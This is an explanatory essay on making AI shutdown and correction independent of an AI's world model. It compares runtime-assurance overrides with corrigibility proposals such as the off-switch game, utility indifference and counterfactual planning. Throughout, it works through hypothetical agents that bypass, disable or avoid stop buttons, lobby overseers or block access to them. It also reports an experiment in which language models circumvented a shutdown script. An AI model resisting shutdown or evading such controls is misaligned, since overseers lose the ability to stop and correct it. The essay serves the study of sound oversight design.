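# Overriding an AI without relying on its world model: what runtime assurance teaches

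## What it means for an override not to depend on an AI's beliefs

An override is any arrangement that lets a person or a device stop an AI system or replace its actions. Examples include the emergency button on a factory robot and the automatic brake in a car. Engineers add overrides because the system in charge may be wrong, and a common error is a false picture of its surroundings. If an AI decides for itself how to treat an order to stop, the mistake that makes the order necessary may also make the order look pointless to the AI.

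Two largely separate bodies of work are relevant to this difficulty. In AI safety, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) asked in *Corrigibility* how to build an AI with no incentive to resist shutdown or repair, and gave the topic its name. In aerospace and robotics, engineers use runtime assurance to keep a system safe in operation. They monitor a controller that nobody has managed to verify and intervene when necessary.

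### A warehouse robot and three ways to stop it

Suppose a robot is carrying pallets to a loading dock. Its camera has missed a worker kneeling behind some crates, so the robot treats the dock as empty and drives towards it. An operator sees the worker and presses stop on a handheld radio unit.

The robot "believes" the dock is empty if its world model, which it uses to predict what its actions will do, gives a low probability to a person being there. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) defines a world model as a mathematical model of a particular world, real or imaginary, with variables that correspond to things one could observe. Here, one variable is whether a person is on the dock. For each action, the robot scores every possible outcome, multiplies each score by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results. It then picks the action with the highest total, called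 the expected utility.

Suppose delivering the pallet scores 10, standing still scores 0 and hitting a person scores −1,000, and the model puts the chance of a person on the dock at one in ten thousand. Driving on is then worth 0.9999 × 10 − 0.0001 × 1,000, or about 9.9, which is more than standing still. The arithmetic is correct, and so are the goals, which treat hitting someone as a disaster. The only error is the one-in-ten-thousand estimate. Much of the AI safety literature, including Holtman's paper, is mainly about badly specified goals, but *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) notes in a footnote that a robot with perfect goals would still need an off switch, because the human may know some crucial fact that the robot lacks.

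In one design, the robot treats a stop order as evidence of danger, so whether it stops depends on its prior estimate of the risk, which the camera error corrupted. Suppose the robot's model assumes that operators press stop on 90% of trips when someone is in danger and on 5% of trips when nobody is, out of nerves or by mistake. By Bayes' rule, the press raises the probability of a person on the dock from 0.01% to about 0.18%. Driving on is still worth about 8.2, so the robot drives on. If the prior estimate had been 0.1%, the same press would have raised the probability to about 1.8%, driving on would have been worth about −7.9, and the robot would have stopped.

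In another design, the robot plans its best route using a model in which pressing the stop button changes nothing. A separate rule checks whether anyone has pressed the button and, if so, keeps the robot still instead of letting it follow the plan. Holtman's proposal works this way. The agent carries out its plan in "go" mode and does nothing in "stop" mode, and its planning model leaves out the stop mode.

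The remaining design sends the button's signal to a separate circuit that applies the brakes without using the robot's estimate of the dock. Commercial machines have similar dedicated stop functions. The *Mobile Robot HD Safety Manual* describes one that the operator triggers with a button on a pendant. The motors stay powered while they slow the robot to a controlled stop, and then their power is cut. The manual rates the function at PLd Category 3. In the relevant machinery-safety standard, "d" is the second-highest of five reliability grades, and Category 3 means that a single fault should not disable the function. The same pendant has a switch for manual driving that the operator must hold in its middle position for the robot to move.

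### Controller, monitor, backup and trusted base

A controller turns information about the surroundings into commands for motors or other machinery. Engineers call the capable but unverified controller that normally acts the primary controller. It need not be a computer, and Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, count a human pilot as one. A monitor watches the state of the system and decides whether the primary controller may act. When the monitor intervenes, a simple backup controller takes over. In the warehouse, the operator is the monitor and the braking circuit is the backup controller. A laser scanner that trips the brakes whenever something enters a zone ahead of the robot could replace the operator.

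Hobbs and colleagues write the safety mechanism as a function with two inputs, the system's state *x* and the primary controller's desired command *u*<sub>des</sub>. Its output is the command *u*<sub>act</sub> that reaches the machinery. This gives "not depending on an AI's beliefs" a fairly exact meaning, which is that the beliefs are not an input to the function. They can shape the desired command, but the mechanism can discard that command. The state *x* still has to come from sensors, which can also err.

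Moving the decision out of the AI helps only if the parts that now make it are sound. In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) use the term "trusted base" for the code that the critical safety properties depend on. Anything outside it can fail without making the system unsafe. Their example is encrypted messaging. If the programs that encrypt and decrypt at the two ends are correct, the messages stay secret even if the network between them is completely insecure. For the robot, the trusted base also includes hardware: the button, the radio link, the relay and the brakes.

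Designers have to show that the AI is outside this base. Jackson and colleagues require one argument that the base is enough to secure the safety property, and another that nothing outside the base can interfere with it. If the AI's computer relays the button's signal to the brakes, or if the AI has a second path to the motors that bypasses the circuit, the AI is inside the trusted base even if the diagram shows it outside.

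### Shutdown and correction

Stopping the robot is a crude remedy. The operator might prefer to tell it that someone is on dock 4 and that it should use dock 5. This is correction, which means changing an AI's goal or plan while it continues to run. Holtman gives the example of an AI whose owners want it to increase human happiness and at first reward it for every smiling person. When it finds the obvious loophole of giving people drugs that make them smile, the owners use an input terminal to send it a new reward function that doesn't count people on those drugs.

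A braking circuit cannot give an AI a new instruction. The instruction has to enter the AI's goals or world model, and the AI's own processing has to use it, so a robot that misreads its camera could also misread "dock 4". A backup controller can substitute a different action without the AI's involvement, but only from the few simple manoeuvres its designers gave it. Shutdown is therefore much easier to make independent of the AI's beliefs than correction is.

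### Taking effect and inviting interference

Any override raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the stop takes effect whatever the AI believes. The second is whether the AI has a reason to interfere beforehand with the override channel, which is whatever path the stop travels along. Here, an AI has a reason to do something when doing it raises expected utility by the AI's own calculation, so it can have a reason to interfere without having a survival instinct.

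Suppose the planner in the robot with the braking circuit knows about the button. The robot can no longer ignore a press, but it can plan around one. Suppose also that one aisle to the dock runs behind steel racking that blocks the radio signal. The robot values the ordinary route at about 9.49, because its model predicts an unnecessary stop on one trip in twenty. It values the route behind the racking at about 9.90 before accounting for the detour, so it will take that route if the detour reduces that value by less than about 0.4. The brakes work perfectly, but the robot has a reason to go where the signal can't reach them. A competent engineer would make the robot brake whenever it loses the signal, but the robot could still avoid a stop in other ways, such as by reaching the dock before the operator can react. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) found the same pattern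 in a small formal game, and so calls for a verified shutdown module that the AI also has no incentive to remove or ignore.

An override can also fail when the robot has no reason to avoid the signal. If its planner ignores the button, the robot values both routes at 9.90 and takes the shorter one. But if the rule that checks for a press runs on the same computer as the camera software and that computer freezes, the robot drives on after a press. The same happens if the program misreads the message as one meant for another vehicle. In Holtman's design, a rule outside the planner stops the robot, and the altered planning model only removes the motive to interfere.

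For the robot that weighs orders, whether it obeys a press and whether it wants a working button depend on the same belief. If its model starts at one in a thousand, it obeys the press. It also prefers a working button to none, even one it could not ignore, with an expected utility of 9.39 against 8.99. At one in ten thousand, it ignores the press, and if it could not, it would expect to do better with the button disabled. Whatever the numbers, the gain from disabling a binding stop equals the probability of a press multiplied by the expected utility of driving on after one, so a robot that expects to gain by ignoring a press also expects to gain by disabling a button it cannot ignore.

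A learning system can pick up the same habit without explicitly planning around the button. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* describes a warehouse robot that people keep shutting down outdoors when it rains, which gives it an incentive to stay inside and sort boxes.

How often real systems interfere is disputed. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems, then warned them that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 circumvented the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. A prompt telling them to comply cut that to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to shut down, or why. Thorstad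 concludes that this is weak evidence for resistance in a catastrophe, which seems right because little was at stake in the task and the instructions conflicted. But the experiment is relevant to whether a stop takes effect. The models had access to the script, and the most effective fix was a clearer explanation, which helps only when the model understands it correctly.

### The corrigibility conditions of 2015

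Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to accept shutdown and correction. Soares and colleagues first described a corrigible AI in broad terms, as one that tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

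They then used a shutdown button as a small test case and set five conditions on the agent's utility function *U*, the scoring rule whose expected value the agent maximises. *U*<sub>N</sub> is the programmers' first, possibly flawed, attempt to write down their ordinary goals.

1. *U* must give the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. *U* must not give it an incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
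3. *U* must not give it an incentive to press the button itself or to cause others to press it.
4. *U* must give it an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent should maximise *U*<sub>N</sub>.

The third condition matters if, for example, a robot scores 20 for a shutdown and 10 for a delivery, because it could then score more by driving at people to make the operator press the shutdown button. The fourth matters if the robot can program a conveyor belt that keeps running after the robot itself has stopped.

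Soares and colleagues knew of no utility function that met all five requirements. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to convert any goal into one that meets the first three and the last, with an extension for the fourth. It also discusses two further requirements from Carey and Everitt, that the AI should keep people informed enough to ask for a shutdown when one would help and that the shutdown should do no harm. Thorstad instead drops the ban on causing shutdown, arguing that an AI about to do something catastrophic might well encourage people to stop it.

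All five conditions are about the robot's incentives rather than its brakes. A robot could satisfy all five and still hit the worker because of a loose wire, and a braking circuit could reliably stop a robot whose utility function violated the first four. Soares and colleagues thought it unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot", since a smarter-than-human agent might find a way past limits that looked solid to the people who set them. They also grant that it is straightforward to make simple agents stop at the press of a button, and say the trouble begins with agents general enough to consider disabling the shutdown code or manipulating the programmers. Their objection therefore matters little for a pallet carrier, but it matters more as the AI that the brakes must stop becomes more capable.

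### Three answers

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose an AI that is uncertain about what people want and therefore treats a press of the off switch as useful information. Orseau and Armstrong, and later Holtman, propose an AI that learns or plans as if nobody would ever interrupt it. This is one way to make an AI indifferent, meaning that it gains nothing from changing whether it is stopped. Runtime-assurance engineers, including Hobbs and colleagues and Lui Sha, place a small verified override outside the AI. Sha's Simplex architecture switches control from an unverified controller to a trusted backup.

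*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) lists indifference, ignorance and uncertainty as ways to counter an AI's resistance to shutdown. All three change the AI itself. External overrides have been in use longer, though mostly against physical dangers. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that earlier work on driving concentrated on problems such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road.

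## The case for an AI that defers because it is uncertain

The off-switch game is a small mathematical model of a robot that can disable its own off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues devised it to find out when such a robot would do better, by its own calculation, to leave the switch working. The robot's job is to maximise one person's utility, but it starts out unsure what that utility is. They found that a working switch is valuable to the robot if the robot is unsure enough and the person tends to press the switch at the right moments.

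### How the game works

The robot is considering one action, such as driving onto the dock, and it moves first. It can bypass the human and act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. The action is worth *U* to the human, which may be negative, and switching the robot off is worth 0.

The human knows *U*, while the robot has only a probability for each value *U* might take. Assume for now that the human never errs, and so allows the action if *U* is zero or more and stops it otherwise. A robot that waits then gets the larger of *U* and 0, written max(*U*, 0). The expected utility of waiting is E[max(*U*, 0)], and that of acting at once is E[*U*]. Since max(*U*, 0) is never less than *U* or 0, its average can't be less than E[*U*] or 0, so waiting is never worse than acting at once or switching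 off. It is strictly better than both if the robot gives some probability to the action being helpful and some to its being harmful.

A robot might put a 60% chance on an action being worth +10 and a 40% chance on its being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for the human to decide is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human stops the action if it is bad.

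If the robot's beliefs no longer include the bad case, the robot is certain of +10, so acting and waiting are both worth 10. It then has no reason to keep the switch, and if waiting takes even a second longer, it has a reason not to wait. This holds even if the bad case is still possible in reality. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had uncertainty about human preferences in mind, but the algebra is the same for uncertainty about facts, such as whether a worker is behind the crates.

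The human's choice also has to correlate with *U*. If lightning were as likely to strike the robot on good trips as on bad ones, the robot would gain nothing by waiting for it. The robot likewise gains nothing by deferring to an operator whose choices it models as unrelated to *U*.

### Operators who press by mistake

People press buttons by accident and fail to press them when they should. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *ε*, whatever the stakes, then waiting in the example with a 40% chance of harm is worth 6 − 14*ε*, which stays above zero until the error rate reaches about 43%. A robot that is 99% sure of +10 values acting at 9.7 and waiting at 9.9 − 10.1*ε*, so it will bypass a human whom it expects to be wrong more than 2% of the time. A robot that is completely certain of +10 will bypass a human whom it expects to make any errors.

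Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a gentler model, in which the human errs mainly when little is at stake and the robot's belief about *U* is a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The robot gains by waiting if

*σ*² · E[*π*′] > |*μ*| · Pr(*C*).

Here *π* is the probability that the human allows the action, *π*′ is how steeply that probability rises as *U* rises, and *C* is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The left side grows with the robot's uncertainty and the human's discernment, while the right side grows with the robot's confidence and how often it expects the human to overrule it. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler has little judgement, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

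Making the robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem. In the simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched its evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more likely to wait but less useful, and its usefulness fell more steeply when it had more actions to choose from.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that a little human error can undo the result when the robot is fairly confident. In its example, a robot assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if Alice is perfectly reliable. Once the chance of a misleading answer passes about 1.2%, Rob does better to book without asking. Alice's answer might mislead because the line is noisy, she is lying, or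 she is deceiving herself. For any error rate above zero, Rob will book without asking if he is confident enough.

This result seems odd because free information is never supposed to hurt a rational agent. Neth explains that if Rob defers, it must do what Alice says, so it gives up the option of hearing her answer and booking anyway. At an error rate of 2%, Rob would book whatever Alice said, so listening to her is worth 40 and deferring is worth slightly less. The warehouse robot that registers a press and drives on is making the same calculation.

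The off-switch game appealed to people because nobody knows how to write down a correct reward function, and a robot that always defers wouldn't need one. But Neth argues that if deference depends on the robot's prior, meaning the probabilities it starts with, designers have to get the prior right instead, which is presumably just as hard.

Neth's other objection is that an AI may not value information at all. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never hurts, but his proof covers only agents that maximise expected utility and are certain they will update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Designers might prefer an AI that gives extra weight to the worst case, and such an AI sometimes does better by its own standard if it avoids evidence that could mislead it. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a realistic AI could reasonably doubt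 that it will update correctly. The objection about misleading answers seems more serious, because it assumes only that people are sometimes wrong and doesn't require an unusual decision rule.

### Doubt that runs out, and doubt in the wrong place

A robot that learns from orders becomes more certain over time. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that infers a person's preferences from a series of orders and may disobey any of them. They proved that the ideal robot obeys every order only if the person never errs. With a fallible person, the robot obeys less as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are in fact best. If the robot's model is right, the person then gets better outcomes than they would from a robot that always obeys.

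Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out a related limit of their game, which is that the robot learns about *U* only from the human's decision. A robot with other sources of information could disable the switch, learn what it needs from those sources, and then decide for itself.

A strong prior can even leave the human with no way to object. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot building one of two Tetris shapes, with two blocks already stacked. For the shape the person wants, the only sensible next move is to put a block at the side. For the other shape, the side and the top are equally sensible. The robot infers the person's goal in the standard way, by assuming that the person acts as though working alone. If it starts with probability *b* on the right shape and sees a block go to the side, Bayes' rule raises that probability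 to 2*b*/(1 + *b*), which is still below one half when *b* is below one third. In that case, the robot places its own block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the person puts the first block on top instead, the robot fills in the side, which also completes the wrong shape.

Their remedy is a robot that treats each human move as a deliberate hint about the goal. The person can then reveal the goal in one move, whatever the robot believed at the start. They prove this for a restricted class of games, provided the true goal is among the candidates the robot considers.

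The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and keeps the human perfectly rational. In its main example, a person wants to delete some files and knows which of two operating systems is running, while the AI knows which system the deletion code is meant for. Old code scores +3 on the old system and −1 on the new one, where it fails harmlessly. New code scores +5 on the new system and −5 on the old one, which it crashes. If the AI always asks, the person should approve only on the new system, and they average +1. If the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, they average +1.75.

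So the best policy for both of them includes sometimes bypassing the human. Giving the human more information, or the AI less, can even make the best policy less deferential. Neither is mistaken in this example, and the AI is justified in bypassing the human because it has seen something the human hasn't. But a robot that wrongly trusts its camera over the operator's eyes could reason the same way.

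### Carey's games

All these robots have some doubt about the thing that matters. Carey asked what happens when the AI is wrong about something it is certain of, and built a series of small games around a single sign error.

A hidden number *θ* is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. The AI can take a safe action, always worth 1 to the human, or a risky one worth 2 − 52*θ*, which is 2 if *θ* is 0 and −50 if *θ* is 1. The programmers wrote this reward correctly with probability 0.9. Otherwise, with probability 0.1, they typed a plus instead of the minus, and the AI values the risky action at 2 + 52*θ*, which is 2 or 54. The AI is uncertain about *θ*, as it should be in the off-switch game, but it gives no probability to the typing error.

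The first game has no off button. The faulty AI takes the risky action whatever the human orders, because 2 and 54 are both more than 1. In 5% of cases the AI is faulty and *θ* is 1, and the human loses 50. These cases lower the human's expected payoff by 2.5, and the other cases can't make up for that because the human gets at most 2 in any of them.

Carey then lets the human order a shutdown after the risky choice but before the payoff. The expected loss stays at 2.5, because the faulty AI values shutting down at 0 and carrying on at 2 or more, so it ignores the order. Better information about *θ* wouldn't help either, because if the human somehow convinced the faulty AI that *θ* was 1, it would value the harmful action at 54.

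Carey then hard-codes the AI to shut down whenever it is told to, and leaves all other decisions to the AI. The human can order the safe action first and a shutdown second. A sound AI follows the first order and scores 1. A faulty one takes the risky path, and the shutdown limits the result to 0. The expected result is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, whatever the AI thinks of the shutdown.

The improvement disappears if the AI can reach the payoff without passing through the point where the button works. The AI knows about the hard-coded stop and expects humans to sometimes give the wrong order. Bypassing the button has the higher expected utility for the faulty AI, so it does that, and the loss of 50 again occurs in 5% of cases.

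Giving the AI a large reward for shutting down doesn't solve this, because a sound AI then shuts down too and the human gets nothing from it. Utility indifference instead compensates the AI for exactly what it would have earned by continuing. In Carey's simple version, this works only if getting around shutdown lowers the AI's reward, because the AI will do so for even a slight gain.

Carey stipulated the 10% error rate, so the games don't measure how often real systems would fail this way. They do show that an AI can be uncertain in exactly the way the theory requires and still ignore every order. Carey adds that an error in the prior or in how the AI discounts future rewards could have the same effect.

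### Testing the robot's model against its orders

One response is to have the AI check its own model before trusting it. Milli and colleagues found that a robot disobeys too often when its model lacks features the person cares about, sometimes so often that blind obedience would have served the person better. Irrelevant extra features were less of a problem and made the robot more obedient.

They proposed a test called policy mixing. The robot obeys every order for a fixed number of rounds. For each order, it infers preferences from that order alone and checks whether those preferences would have led it to choose the same action. A robot with an adequate model should nearly always pass, because it can find some preferences that explain almost any single order. If too many orders fit no preferences it can represent, its model is probably missing something, and it keeps obeying permanently.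 Otherwise, it starts to use its own judgement. In simulations with ten trial orders, this robot did better than an untested one when features were missing from its model and just as well when none were.

Carey's counterexample is a robot whose model represents two different actions as one. The human repeatedly orders the better action. The robot predicts the single action in its model every time and records every prediction as correct, so it passes the test perfectly and takes over. But whenever it chooses that action for itself, its machinery always carries out the worse one. If the better action is shutting down, the robot ignores shutdown orders indefinitely.

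In the warehouse, this could be a robot whose single concept of halting covers both stopping until further notice and pausing until the way looks clear. It would predict correctly that the operator wants it to halt. Then it would pause, find no one in the camera image, and drive on. The test compares orders with the model's description of them, so it can't catch an error built into the description.

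### Whether a request changes what the AI prefers

Thorstad thinks arguments of this kind underrate what a plain request can do, at least when catastrophe is at stake. He is responding to a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who proves under six assumptions that an agent will act to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses it. Thorstad replies that the theorem describes the agent's preferences before anyone has asked it to stop.

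Thorstad compares the AI to a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it than leave it, but prefers to drop it once told to. Thorstad therefore adds an earlier step to Thornley's set-up, in which a human may request a shutdown and the AI revises its beliefs before deciding what to do about the button. The request is credible evidence that continuing could be disastrous, especially if people can say how worried they are. Because a catastrophe would be so bad, many agents would then expect to do better by shutting down.

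An AI that puts some value on respecting people's wishes also has a reason to comply with a request to stop, even if it learns nothing about the danger, because carrying on would now mean defying someone. Thorstad argues that anyone who still expects the AI to resist must assume that it is badly confused about morality and human preferences or hardly cares about them, and needs to defend that assumption. Thorstad adds that a dog can also be imperfectly obedient without being a danger to its owner.

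The warehouse robot starts with a one-in-ten-thousand chance that someone is on the dock, and it should stop once that chance passes about 1%. An order can raise the chance that far only if operators are roughly 100 times as likely to give it when someone is in danger as when nobody is. Operators press the ordinary stop button on 90% of dangerous trips and 5% of safe ones, a ratio of only 18. An emergency order would be enough if they gave it on less than 0.9% of safe trips. So Thorstad is right that an emphatic request can succeed where an ordinary one fails. But if the robot had started at one in a million, the same order would have had to be 10,000 times as likely in danger as in safety.

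This robot is wrong only about where a person is, not about morality. Thorstad's account of what the other side must assume therefore seems incomplete, because an ordinary mistake of fact can be enough if the AI is confident in it. The same could hold for larger harms. Neth borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which an AI's plan to stop climate change would turn the sky permanently orange, and the AI is confident that people would approve.

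Carey's faulty AI, by contrast, has the severe confusion about human preferences that Thorstad wants someone to defend, and a single wrong character of code causes it. Carey argues that a shutdown button exists for occasions when every other assurance has failed, so its designers should expect some such error. That is a good reason to plan for such errors, even if nobody knows how common they are.

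Respect gives the robot a more reliable reason to defer, because that reason doesn't depend on its estimate of the danger. A robot that counted defiance as a loss of 9 would stop on the first press, since it values driving on at only about 8.2. But Thorstad's extra step applies only once a request has arrived. Before then, the robot can still expect to do better on the route where the radio signal can't reach it, unless it also values being reachable.

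Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, builds both values into an AI with five separate goals in strict order of priority. Deferring to people and preserving their access to the switch come before truthfulness and low impact, and the task comes last, so no amount of success at the task can outweigh a refusal to stop. Nayebi proves that such an AI is corrigible in an off-switch game where the players see only part of the situation, and extends the guarantee to longer tasks even if the AI learns the five goals with some error. The AI doesn't have to doubt the value of its plan to obey, but it still has to recognise an order to stop and match it to the right action, which Carey's robot with the merged actions failed to do.

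### What each side needs the AI to believe

Uncertainty leads an AI to defer only if it gives the real danger enough probability for a human's order to change its decision. How much is enough depends on how reliable the AI takes people to be. If its model leaves the danger out, the danger has a probability of zero, and under Bayes' rule no order can raise it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for an AI that learns a person's utilities from the preferences they communicate. The AI never disables the switch when the human is fully rational, but when the human is fallible, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain and does not believe that it has seen something decisive that the human has missed.

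Thorstad's argument doesn't require the AI to start with as much doubt, because the request itself adds some. But the AI must understand the request and believe it is sincere. It must also either treat such requests as strong evidence or value compliance for its own sake.

Carey wants a shutdown that works even when the AI's reward function, prior and list of available actions are wrong, and sets three requirements for it:

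1. A small, verified module that watches for shutdown commands can override the AI's actions.
2. The AI has no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module.
3. The AI has some small incentive to keep the module around.

The first requirement does not depend on the AI's beliefs, but the other two concern incentives, which the AI calculates from its world model. Carey mentions an AI that finds a slightly profitable use for the button's physical or computing resources. An AI that mistakenly believed it had found such a use would have the same reason to take the button apart. Carey thinks it is quite feasible to describe a system that meets all three requirements within the same framework as the off-switch game, but does not construct one.

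## The case for an AI whose planning leaves the off switch out

Another family of designs keeps the AI's world model but stops its predictions about shutdown from guiding its choices. The AI doesn't have to doubt its own judgement or understand why anyone would want to stop it.

### Paying the AI for being stopped

Stuart Armstrong devised utility indifference, the scheme from Carey's games that gives a stopped AI the reward it would have expected from carrying on. The warehouse robot valued the ordinary route at 9.49 and the route behind the steel racking at 9.90. It expects to be stopped on about 5% of trips. If the designers credit it with 8.2 for each stop, the value it would expect from driving on after the button is pressed, the ordinary route gains 0.41 and is also worth 9.90. The brakes still stop the robot, but the credit removes its reason to avoid them.

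These figures come from the robot's own model and could be badly wrong, but the compensating reward still cancels the loss. A robot that has missed the worker on the dock therefore has no more reason to avoid the signal than one that sees perfectly.

The compensating reward has to be exact, however. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) simulates an agent that runs a car factory. The agent gets a reward of 2 for each petrol car until people press a button to end petrol production. After that, it gets a reward of −2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. In each step it can build ten cars, or build nine and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. Without lobbying, people press the button at the end of step 6. Holtman varied the reward for an electric car after the press. At 1.5, the agent lobbied for five steps and delayed the press to step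 9. At 2.5, it lobbied for an earlier press, which then came at step 5. Of the seven values Holtman tried, only a reward of exactly 2 stopped the agent from lobbying.

Nobody could set such a figure by hand for a complicated system, and if people chose it when they pressed the button, the agent would have a reason to lobby them. Holtman credits Armstrong with seeing that the agent can calculate the figure itself when the button is pressed.

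But an exact balance gives the AI no reason to protect the button either. If the aisle behind the racking is half a metre shorter, the robot takes it and the operator's signal no longer reaches the brakes. Carey's games exposed this weakness. Holtman's 2021 paper describes a paperclip-making agent that receives instructions through an input terminal. The agent is indifferent to the terminal's signal, but it could turn the terminal's metal into paperclips. Holtman would put the terminal far from the factory and keep scrap and spare parts that take less effort to use close by, so that the agent never gains by dismantling the terminal. That works only if the agent's learned model gets the distances and effort roughly right, so the remedy again depends on the AI's beliefs.

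### Learning as if nobody will interrupt

Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that earns 1 for carrying in a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and people shut the robot down in the rain, which earns it 0. Carrying boxes therefore averages only about 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

Orseau and Armstrong first change the interruption so that it temporarily replaces the robot's policy, the rule by which it picks actions, with another, such as halting. The learning process then treats the halt as if the robot had chosen it. They call a robot safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns to act as it should if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again.

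Whether a robot has this property depends on a detail of its learning rule. Q-learning keeps a table with an estimated value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each action *a* in each state *s*. After each action, it moves the entry towards

*r* + *γ* · max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′),

where *r* is the reward the robot has just received, *s*′ is the state it has reached and *γ* is a discount on later rewards. The maximum covers every action *a*′ available in the new state, so the estimate assumes the best next action, whatever the robot actually does next. If someone forces it to halt outdoors, the entry for going outdoors still reflects the value of carrying a box, which is 1 if we ignore the discount.

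A similar rule called Sarsa uses the value of the action the robot actually takes next. When that action is a forced halt, its low value reduces the entry for going outdoors to about 0.5. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. They repair Sarsa by changing the update so that, when someone interrupts the robot, it uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the imposed one.

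The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite world where the robot can get from any state to any other and keeps trying every action everywhere. A loading dock where a collision can kill someone isn't such a world, because the robot can't get back to the state before the collision. Orseau and Armstrong also prove that an ideal learner, which no real computer could run, has a weaker form of the property in every deterministic environment that a computer could simulate. They leave open whether the property extends to policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly. Reinforcement learning for language models mostly uses these methods.

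The guarantee also makes the stop less reliable while the robot is learning. If an interruption always worked, a robot that people always stopped at the same spot could never learn what lay beyond it. The robot therefore obeys a press only with some probability, which rises towards 1. For the ideal learner, that probability after *t* steps is 1 − 1/log(*t* + 1). After a million steps, the learner would still have about a 7% chance at each step of carrying on despite a press. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether the probability could rise faster.

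The robot should also anticipate some interruptions. If people shut it down at 2 a.m. every night, it should put its pallet down beforehand, but a robot that learns as if nobody will interrupt it has no reason to. Orseau and Armstrong think scheduled stops may need a completely different solution.

### Planning in a world without interlocks

Holtman's counterfactual planning applies a similar idea to an AI that plans with an explicit world model. Holtman's agent has three interlocks, which are mechanisms that stop a machine under set conditions. At each step, the agent works as follows.

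1. The agent adds its latest observations to a record and learns from the record how the world responds to its actions.
2. It uses what it has learned to build a simulated future, the planning world, that starts from the present situation. It then finds the policy with the highest expected utility there. The planning world may include a stop button and people who press it, but a press does nothing to limit what the simulated agent can do next.
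3. In the real world, the agent also has a mode that reads "go" or "stop". The mode changes to "stop" if someone has pressed the button, if the agent has run for longer than a set time, or if its expected utility in the planning world exceeds a set ceiling. It never changes back.
4. In "go" mode, the agent does what the best policy in the planning world would do. In "stop" mode, it does nothing, although designers could substitute a prepared shutdown routine.

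Holtman distinguishes between the simulated agent and the real one. Only the simulated agent tries to maximise the reward, and nothing in its world can stop it, so it gains nothing directly by disabling the button. The real agent just follows the rule in step 4. Holtman uses this distinction to answer the objection that a clever enough agent will notice that the interlocks limit its reward and will remove them.

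The three triggers depend to different degrees on what the AI believes. The time limit needs only a clock. The button trigger doesn't depend on the AI's beliefs if designers wire it to the button's signal, but it does if they take the button's position from the AI's model of its surroundings.

The utility ceiling can't be independent of the AI's world model, because that model produces the expected utility being checked. Holtman includes the ceiling in case an AI becomes powerful faster than people can react, and measures power by how well the AI expects to achieve its goals. An AI that has found a way to take over more machines, but wrongly gives it a 1% chance of working, will expect a modest utility and keep running. An AI that overestimates its chances of success will stop unnecessarily. The ceiling should work better against an AI that plans to tamper with its own reward signal, since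 it would usually expect an enormous score.

### How the interlocks can still fail

Holtman acknowledges that the simulated agent has no direct reason to control the button but may have an indirect one. Suppose its goal is to make paperclips and it considers threatening people until they help. The people in its planning world resemble real people, so they are less likely to give in while they can reach a stop button. The best plan may therefore start with blocking access to the button, even though pressing it would have no effect on the simulated agent. Holtman wants overseers to watch for this and press the button before access is blocked. If the AI predicts that they will always do so in time, the incentive disappears, but an AI that underestimates their speed would still try.

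Leaving the interlocks out of the AI's planning can also make it mispredict what people will do. In simulations of a related design, the people in the planning world had no working terminal for correcting the agent, so they attacked it. An AI that predicts such an attack has a reason to prepare for it, although real people with a working terminal might never attack.

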